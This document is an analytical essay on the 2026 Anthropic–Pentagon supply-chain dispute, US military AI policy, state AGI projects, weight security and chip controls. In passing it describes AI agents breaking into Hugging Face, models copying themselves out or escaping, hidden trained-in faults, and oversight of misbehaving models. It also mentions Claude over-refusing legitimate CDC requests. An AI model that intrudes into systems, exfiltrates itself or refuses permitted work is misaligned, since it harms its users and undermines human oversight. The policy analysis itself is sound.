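Two events made a compromise harder. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this to press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

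Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. He would be treating Anthropic as a danger to the armed forces in the first case and as essential to them in the second.

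Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, "makes military decisions", but that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

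Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him "we are very close here". The department gave itself six months to phase Claude out, and during that time American forces reportedly used the model to suggest targets in Iran.

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under the second. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. It distinguishes the two designations in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

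| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military purchasing | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
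| Failure to give notice first | Illegal | Harmless, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The government's case began with a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic responded with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that after delivering a model to a classified network it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users type. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before operational use.

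Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral and political judgements into the next version before delivering it. This is a better argument, because whoever trains a model shapes its behaviour, and testers can't try every situation that might trigger a hidden fault. The department also can't avoid the problem by keeping the version it has, because that version soon becomes outdated.

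Rita Lin, the judge in California, ruled that the designation was illegal retaliation for protected speech and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left a lack of "trust" as the only reason that applied to Anthropic alone. Lin found that officials had lost that trust because of the company's public statements. Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in the memorandum as a reason the risk had grown. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

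The ruling had little immediate effect at the Pentagon. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld that designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In his reading, a company that does this "manipulates" its product under the 2018 law even if it has "noble intentions", because the definition depends on the company's actions and not its motives. He also wrote that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in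 amber".

Katsas based his free speech analysis on the order of events, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the department kept negotiating. The department acted only when he rejected the contract term.

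The courts' different definitions explain much of the split, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But Katsas and Lin drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same events. The timing of those events cannot settle the question, because Amodei rejected the term and publicly criticised it on the same day. Michael's references to the press are direct evidence for Lin's view. Katsas's best evidence is the department's patience before February.

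A supplier that can influence a military model does seem to be a risk, but this applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI as much as to Anthropic. A developer that signs an "all lawful uses" contract can still alter its next model, and one that planned sabotage would have every reason to sign and keep quiet. Anthropic's open refusal is therefore poor evidence that it would secretly tamper with Claude. It is somewhat better evidence that a model trained on the company's principles might refuse an order at a bad moment.

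Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress used "manipulate" to mean deliberate deception, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of a restriction, because the 2018 law lists the word with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations receive. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.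 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### The June 2026 memorandum

While the case was in court, Trump made the department's position general policy. On 5 June he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. He told them to make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

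Trump addressed this order to agencies, which are to carry it out "through contractual clauses or other means", so it binds a company only once it is in a contract. It goes further than a ban on altering models, because the company must not even be able to alter them. The effect depends on where the model runs. Anthropic says it already has no such ability on the government's own classified computers. If the model runs in a company's cloud, the company can usually update it or switch it off at any time, and would have to give up some of that control.

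The policy's text doesn't settle whether a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has "prevented" some uses of it, though arguably it has. If agencies interpret the policy that way, it also covers how companies train models, which is where Katsas found the risk. Otherwise, it covers only remote control of systems already in use.

The rule lets commanders be confident that the system in the field is the one testers approved, but it could also delay repairs. A developer that discovered a dangerous fault in a fielded model, such as the recklessness Anthropic found in its own models this summer, would need permission before fixing it.

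Trump's memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with it, including subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. This lets the government drop a supplier without declaring it a threat to national security, the more drastic step it took against Anthropic. But "pattern of conduct" is vague enough to make any company cautious about objecting.

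Trump's memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, prohibits unlawful surveillance, and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law. He also repealed President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance, which had listed uses of AI that agencies had to avoid. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the new text "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The ban on unlawful surveillance also does not address Amodei's complaint that surveillance law is out of date.

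Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to revise the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons and told him to review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned clients that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The excerpt it published permits all lawful purposes but bars its system from directing autonomous weapons by itself where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safety systems running. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but he had identified a real difference. OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons restates limits the government has set for itself,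 while Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the government's rules allowed more.

In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). They include OpenAI, Google, Oracle and SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to ExecutiveGov. Hegseth's January order suggests that the agreements contain the "any lawful use" clause, though companies may have negotiated side terms as OpenAI did. The department said it wanted several suppliers so that it would not depend on one, which is also the aim of Trump's memorandum. Having eight suppliers also means the government has less to lose from banning one.

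Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The centre reviews them for national security risks such as misuse in cyberattacks. These reviews may make companies more careful about releasing a dangerous model to the public, but the Pentagon's contracts make them less able to restrict how soldiers use the same model.

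### The accord of 29 September

Four days after Anthropic lost its appeal, Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and signed an agreement on the safety of frontier models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants. The companies promised four layers of checks, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. They also promised to guard against AI entering systems it was not meant to access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

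Trump offered support for the rapid construction of data centres, which many communities oppose, and the companies promised to benefit the places where they build. He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

The agreement is voluntary. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that it is only "morally binding", though Congress might later turn it into law. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That criticism is fair because the agreement has no penalties, although outside auditors could still embarrass a company that broke its word.

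The four layers cover how companies check their models, not what the armed forces may do with them. So in the same year, the government made limits on military use a reason to exclude a supplier and let companies supervise their own safety at home.

### Effects on models, staff and competition

Claude Gov is the clearest example of a product changed for military customers. To protect its commercial model, Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, runs software that can detect and sometimes block harmful requests, and sets a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the software cannot block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department. Training is therefore the only one of these protections that can still stop a user, and Katsas treated that training as part of the security risk. If his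 ruling stands, companies have a legal reason to put fewer of their own values into military models.

Some refusals are unhelpful, and military customers have good reason to want them removed. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, apparently because they resembled dangerous ones. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A specialised model can drop such refusals and still keep some limits, as Claude Gov did.

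Employees seem to have less influence than in 2018, when protests led Google to leave Project Maven. This time employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, a competitor, and 38 people who work in AI told Lin's court that the government's actions discouraged open debate about the technology. OpenAI and Google signed their classified-network agreements anyway. It is harder to tell whether engineers have become less willing to object inside their companies, because people who keep quiet leave no record.

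The designation quickly hurt Anthropic's business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with doubts, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic, as a party to the litigation, estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, though Lin suspended the broadest ones in March. But in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider removing Anthropic's products entirely. MeriTalk explained that in April contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work, but a company that serves both the Pentagon and other customers may find it simpler to use one model for everything.

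Anthropic also kept some bargaining power because the government wanted its Mythos model. In April, while one part of the administration defended the designation in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the NSA, part of the Department of War, was using it. Lin cited this as a sign that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. This also suggests that a company can resist the Pentagon for longer if no competitor sells an equally good product.

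### Who should decide?

The government makes a serious democratic argument that voters can remove a president but did not choose Amodei and cannot dismiss him. If each of eight suppliers had its own list of forbidden missions, officers would have to consult eight sets of private rules before using AI in a war. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Although Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a wider role in operations, no commander would want to make such a call during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration.

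Thayer also accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and Lin accepted that it can choose its suppliers. The disagreement is about what the government may do to a company that refuses. If a company refuses to sell, the armed forces can still do anything lawful with another supplier's model. A ban that makes other contractors drop the company costs it far more than the lost sale and discourages other companies from refusing.

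Anthropic's two limits also call for different answers. Its objection to autonomous warfare was mainly about reliability, and a manufacturer is entitled to tell a buyer that a product isn't ready. The developer often knows more about a model's faults than the customer, and the Pentagon has few people to check for them. The Pentagon could still test the model and decide to accept the risk, as it does with other weapons. The objection to mass surveillance was a political judgement that some legal surveillance should not happen. A company has no special authority on that question, although it can refuse to take part.

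In practice, "lawful" often means whatever the executive's own lawyers have approved, sometimes in secret. Judges are reluctant to interfere during a war. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, weighing the conduct of "an active military conflict" against financial harm to "a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If elected officials should set the limits, Congress has the best claim to do it. It could define how much human control an autonomous weapon needs and what the government may do with data about Americans, and those rules would apply to every supplier and every administration.

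## Secrecy, export controls and proposals for a state AGI project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on competition with China, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report defined AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence.

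Private companies would still do most of the work. Congress would give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority a government order can have, so chipmakers would have to fill those orders before commercial ones.

The evidence behind the proposal was thin. In their main findings on AI, the commissioners wrote that the United States led in models, computing power and advanced chips, and did not describe a Chinese programme to build AGI. They relied instead on the general principle that whoever leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power, especially where the first mover has an advantage. But Britain was first with both the tank and the aircraft carrier and gained little from either. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was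 also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, the supplier of Maven. Gibbons cites the recommendation as an example of the Manhattan Project comparison. A race would shorten the time that Gibbons argues the government needs to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

### The Genesis Mission

A year later, President Trump used the same comparison for a very different programme, the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science. In an order of 24 November 2025, he called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but he did not mention AGI (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, is building a shared platform of supercomputers, government data, AI agents and robotic laboratories. Researchers are supposed to use it to train models for particular fields, test hypotheses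 and automate experiments. The aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

| | USCC proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Acquire AGI | Speed up science with AI |
| Legal basis | A new law | A presidential order under existing law |
| Money | New multi-year funding, with no amount given | Whatever Congress has appropriated |
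| Power over companies | First claim on chips and other equipment | None beyond what companies agree to |
| Military part | The Defense Secretary sets priorities for equipment | Three of 18 challenges concern weapons or nuclear materials |

By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That is about a seventh of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money, and roughly 1% of what private firms spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Department of Energy's first call for proposals offered $293.76 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). The largest award announced in July was $60 million over three years for work on nuclear energy. Participants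 included 142 universities and 157 companies, by the department's count. By October the programme had 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

Some of the money may not be new. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that Representative Deborah Ross warned that cuts to the Energy Department would damage the mission. She pointed to billions of dollars in cancelled grants and a proposed 7% cut to the department's Office of Science. Zhang reports that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, denies diverting other research funds to it.

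AI companies take part voluntarily. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (Department of Energy, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI among those that signed memorandums in December 2025. According to the Department, partners had pledged more than $800 million by July, including computing credits, access to models and some cash. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the tech industry's contribution reached $2.4 billion in October. Companies probably value their credits at the prices they charge customers, so the real cost to them is lower.

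The military part of the mission is narrow and does not give the government an AGI or control over the companies trying to build one. The Pentagon and the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons are planning to use AI to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon parts. The nuclear agency also wants to qualify new materials faster and trace the debris of a nuclear explosion to its source, which could strengthen deterrence because a state that smuggled a bomb into an American city could not count on staying anonymous.

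### Who should build AGI?

Competing private companies in the United States now work in a loose partnership with the government. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) treats the degree of centralisation in AGI development as one of the main factors that would decide who gains from AGI. The table sets out the usual arguments about four arrangements.

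| Arrangement | Speed | Security | Safety | Who holds the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | Fast, because they race for customers | Several targets, unevenly protected | Outsiders can test released models, but rivals may cut corners | Executives and investors |
| Partnership | Public money and land can ease shortages | Contracts can require protection | Officials can test models before release | Executives and officials, who come to depend on each other |
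| One state-led project | Pools chips and staff, after a disruptive merger | One target, well guarded but very attractive | No domestic rival to outrun, but few outside critics | The president and the project's leaders |
| Nationalised companies | A takeover could cause long delays | The state can impose the same rules everywhere | The builder and the regulator are the same | The state, which also controls civilian AI |

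People with opposing politics can support nationalisation. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues from the left that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that oligarchs cannot be trusted with it. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for expropriation without a rescue for investors and objects that the industry is "embedding itself within the Security State". But public ownership could hand AI to the security state. An official who wanted the armed forces to control AGI could accept Ackerman's premise and most of his policy.

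A more modest proposal in Congress is to study a state AGI project. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina filed the amendment that would give the Pentagon's AI chief a duty to prepare for AGI. Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, also asked for an assessment of "a centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop it. The assessment would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staff and defences against spies.

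A single project could be faster because it would combine several companies' chips and researchers. But it would also have to merge firms with different software and habits, and obtain security clearances for staff, many of whom are foreign citizens who would have difficulty getting them. The Pentagon does not have enough secure computing power even for its present work. If the forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are right, a year-long merger could lose more time than it saved. The case for merging is stronger if such AI is further away.

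Whether one project would be more secure depends on what a thief wants. Suppose four companies each have a 20% chance of losing their model weights to a foreign state in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

A single project would be safer if its risk of theft stayed below 59%. But if only the best model is worth stealing, today's risk is 20%, and the single project would have to stay below that while every foreign intelligence service concentrated on it.

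On safety, a merger would remove the pressure from domestic competitors, which matters in race models such as the one by Armstrong and his co-authors. The project could spend an extra three months testing without an American rival overtaking it. But China would remain a rival, and would probably regard an openly declared national AGI project as a bid for dominance. Outside checks would also become harder. A classified project would probably not have let METR's investigators publish their findings on the Hugging Face attack, and might not have let them in at all.

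The clearest difference between one project and several is in who would hold power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought tentatively opposed merging projects because they thought it would concentrate power dangerously, though they found the effects on racing and security uncertain. Their reasoning is persuasive. An official who gives an illegal order today needs other people to carry it out, and some may refuse. If one project had the only AGI, and the AGI obeyed whoever controlled it, that person would need far fewer people. If several companies have their own models, the government can turn to another company when one misbehaves, and the public has some protection against misconduct by the government.

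Private ownership has the same problem in a milder form. Voters can at least dismiss a president, but they would struggle to judge how the president used a secret project. A partnership avoids the worst concentration of power if the government can enforce its terms without taking over the companies. Generous and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for the nuclear weapons laboratories, which would have closer ties to AI companies and a large secure computing centre called an "AI Factory for Defense Science". Laboratory staff would use the centre to search for weapons breakthroughs on a scale that an enemy might attempt, so that they could warn the government before the methods spread.

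### Protecting model weights

All four arrangements depend on preventing theft of the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that a developer's defences should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
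| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | The most important operations of the most capable states |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a study, co-written by the security company's chief executive, that identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and estimated which attackers could manage each. Asking which attackers a company can stop is more useful than asking whether it is "secure", because a system that keeps out criminals may do little against Chinese intelligence.

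A government that believed AGI would be decisive would need SL5. Specialists are still working out what that means in practice. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of detailed requirements for data centres. The standard is meant to be "productivity-optimised", which suggests that strict security is expected to slow research, so a developer may have to accept slower progress to protect its lead.

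Congress's main response to theft by foreign states does not require companies to do anything. The text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws. The director of the NSA must:

1. identify weaknesses in advanced AI that foreign states could use for theft or sabotage
2. identify which parts of the supply chain or development process would help a rival if it gained access
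3. set out how developers can prevent, detect and recover from such attacks
4. publish guidance, which may be classified

The NSA may work with companies "on a voluntary basis" and provide computing resources. Congress set no deadline in this section and did not specify which security level companies should reach. According to Congress Docket, an earlier House bill, H.R. 3919, would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for systems whose theft would gravely threaten national security.

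Section 1513 of the same act has more force. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), its security framework for the Pentagon's AI must balance costs against benefits. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the Pentagon must write the framework into its purchasing regulations or impose it in a similar way, so contractors will have to comply. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that this gives suppliers a commercial reason to design secure systems from the start. That is plausible, particularly for a company that uses the same data centres for military and civilian customers.

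However, this approach reaches only contractors. Once the Pentagon finishes removing Anthropic's products, it will have no contract it can use to demand better protection for Anthropic's weights, even though they would be just as useful to China as before.

Besides weights, a rival could steal the ideas that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applied the same approach to these ideas and identified 44 ways to obtain them. A company can keep weights on a few guarded computers, but ideas are in code, messages and people's heads, and a spy may learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND thinks most leading developers may already take the measures needed at the lower levels. The higher levels would involve closer control of employees, including what they may discuss and with whom.

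Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon consider borrowing from the rules for Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons. In American law such information is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government document. If Congress applied the same rule to AI, a researcher who found a better training method might need permission to tell a colleague. The rule would be much harder to enforce in AI than in nuclear physics, because thousands of researchers already know most of the relevant science.

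### Controls on chips

Export controls keep hardware, rather than ideas, from a rival. Companies need a US licence to sell certain advanced chips to China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) pointed out that Chinese users could get around the controls by renting computing power from data centres outside China. Models trained there could then be sent to China in minutes.

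The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre's owner will therefore need to identify its actual customers, including any that operate through shell companies.

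It is too early to measure the effect. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reports from unnamed sources that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. With a release every year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot would thus fall about three more months behind, even if each new model were as competitive at release as its predecessor had been. Kimi now trails the best public American models by about three months, so the gap would roughly double.

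This is a company's forecast of its own difficulties, and companies have an interest in how governments see them. Moonshot might also find other chips or train more efficiently. Sebastian Raschka's estimate of the gap dates from 3 December, two weeks after the rule took effect, so it cannot show whether the rule is working.

American policy is also inconsistent. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that the Trump administration was trying to approve sales of powerful AI chips to China while Congress was cutting other links. The 2026 defence act bans DeepSeek's AI models across the Pentagon and the DeepSeek app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. It also restricts American investment in Chinese AI and authorises $150 million a year for two years to enforce those restrictions, about nine times the annual amount the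 Treasury requested in 2024.

Congress is negotiating the defence bill for fiscal 2027. On 3 December it was still considering stricter chip controls, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Basumallik and colleagues found provisions on autonomous weapons, AI purchasing and adversaries' capabilities in the versions committees had drafted by July. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon.

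### Do security priorities push safety aside?

Critics of military AI often say that treating it as a strategic weapon makes everyone less careful, and some of this has already happened. Hegseth wants new commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. But AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) shows that Congress gave the Pentagon until 1 June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing models and until 1 January 2028 to assess its major systems. Soldiers could use a model released in January 2026 for almost two years before the law required the Pentagon to assess it by this method, and the supplier would have replaced it several times by then.

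The requirement also excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research and testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful models may have very few users. For example, an AI that helped thirty officers plan cyberattacks could go unassessed.

The law still adds a check, though a slow one, because the Pentagon had no comparable department-wide framework before. Miles Brundage found that competition for customers had also shortened outside testing before Hegseth issued his strategy, so it is hard to say how much of the haste comes from military priorities.

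Secrecy also removes outside scrutiny. Anthropic cannot monitor Claude on classified networks, so only the government could detect reckless behaviour there, and the Pentagon has few people to look for it. There is no public evidence of such an incident, but the public would probably not hear of one.

Security work has also produced measures that safety researchers want. The Commerce Department and the NSA now test some models before release, although companies take part voluntarily. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it waives its normal approval process for an autonomous weapon. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), by an organisation that studies deceptive AI, counts seven useful security provisions in the defence act. It argues that a misaligned model is itself a security threat because it could undermine human command. Many defences work against both spies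 and misaligned models. For example, a data centre that can stop a spy from copying the weights is also better able to stop a model from copying itself to outside computers.

Generous and colleagues make an unusual safety argument for secrecy. They compare publishing plans for catching a misbehaving model to giving an enemy one's war plans, because developers train models on public text. They want the government to study rogue AI on a computer with no outside connection, and to prepare teams in case a dangerous system escapes. Their argument is reasonable for particular tests, since a model that has read the questions may learn to pass. It is weaker for safety research in general, because outsiders can't find mistakes in a method they have never seen.

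Armed forces also have their own reasons to want reliable AI, since a drone that attacks the wrong side or a planning tool that reports a nonexistent bridge is no use to a commander. But they may still object to other safety measures. The Pentagon would consider an AI reliable if it followed every order perfectly, including orders that Anthropic would have trained it to refuse. A department that expects a war soon may also reasonably accept faults that it would reject in peacetime. Hegseth told his staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war", although Congress had not declared war, and Kraus expects this could make the new assessments less cautious than the law suggests.

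Beyond these effects, most of the argument is prediction. Nobody has observed a state AGI project, so its likely accident record is a guess based on history and on how other secret programmes behave. The claim that chip controls will give American companies time to be careful is also a guess. The companies could use a longer lead to do more testing or to build the next model, and no law or contract requires them to choose testing.
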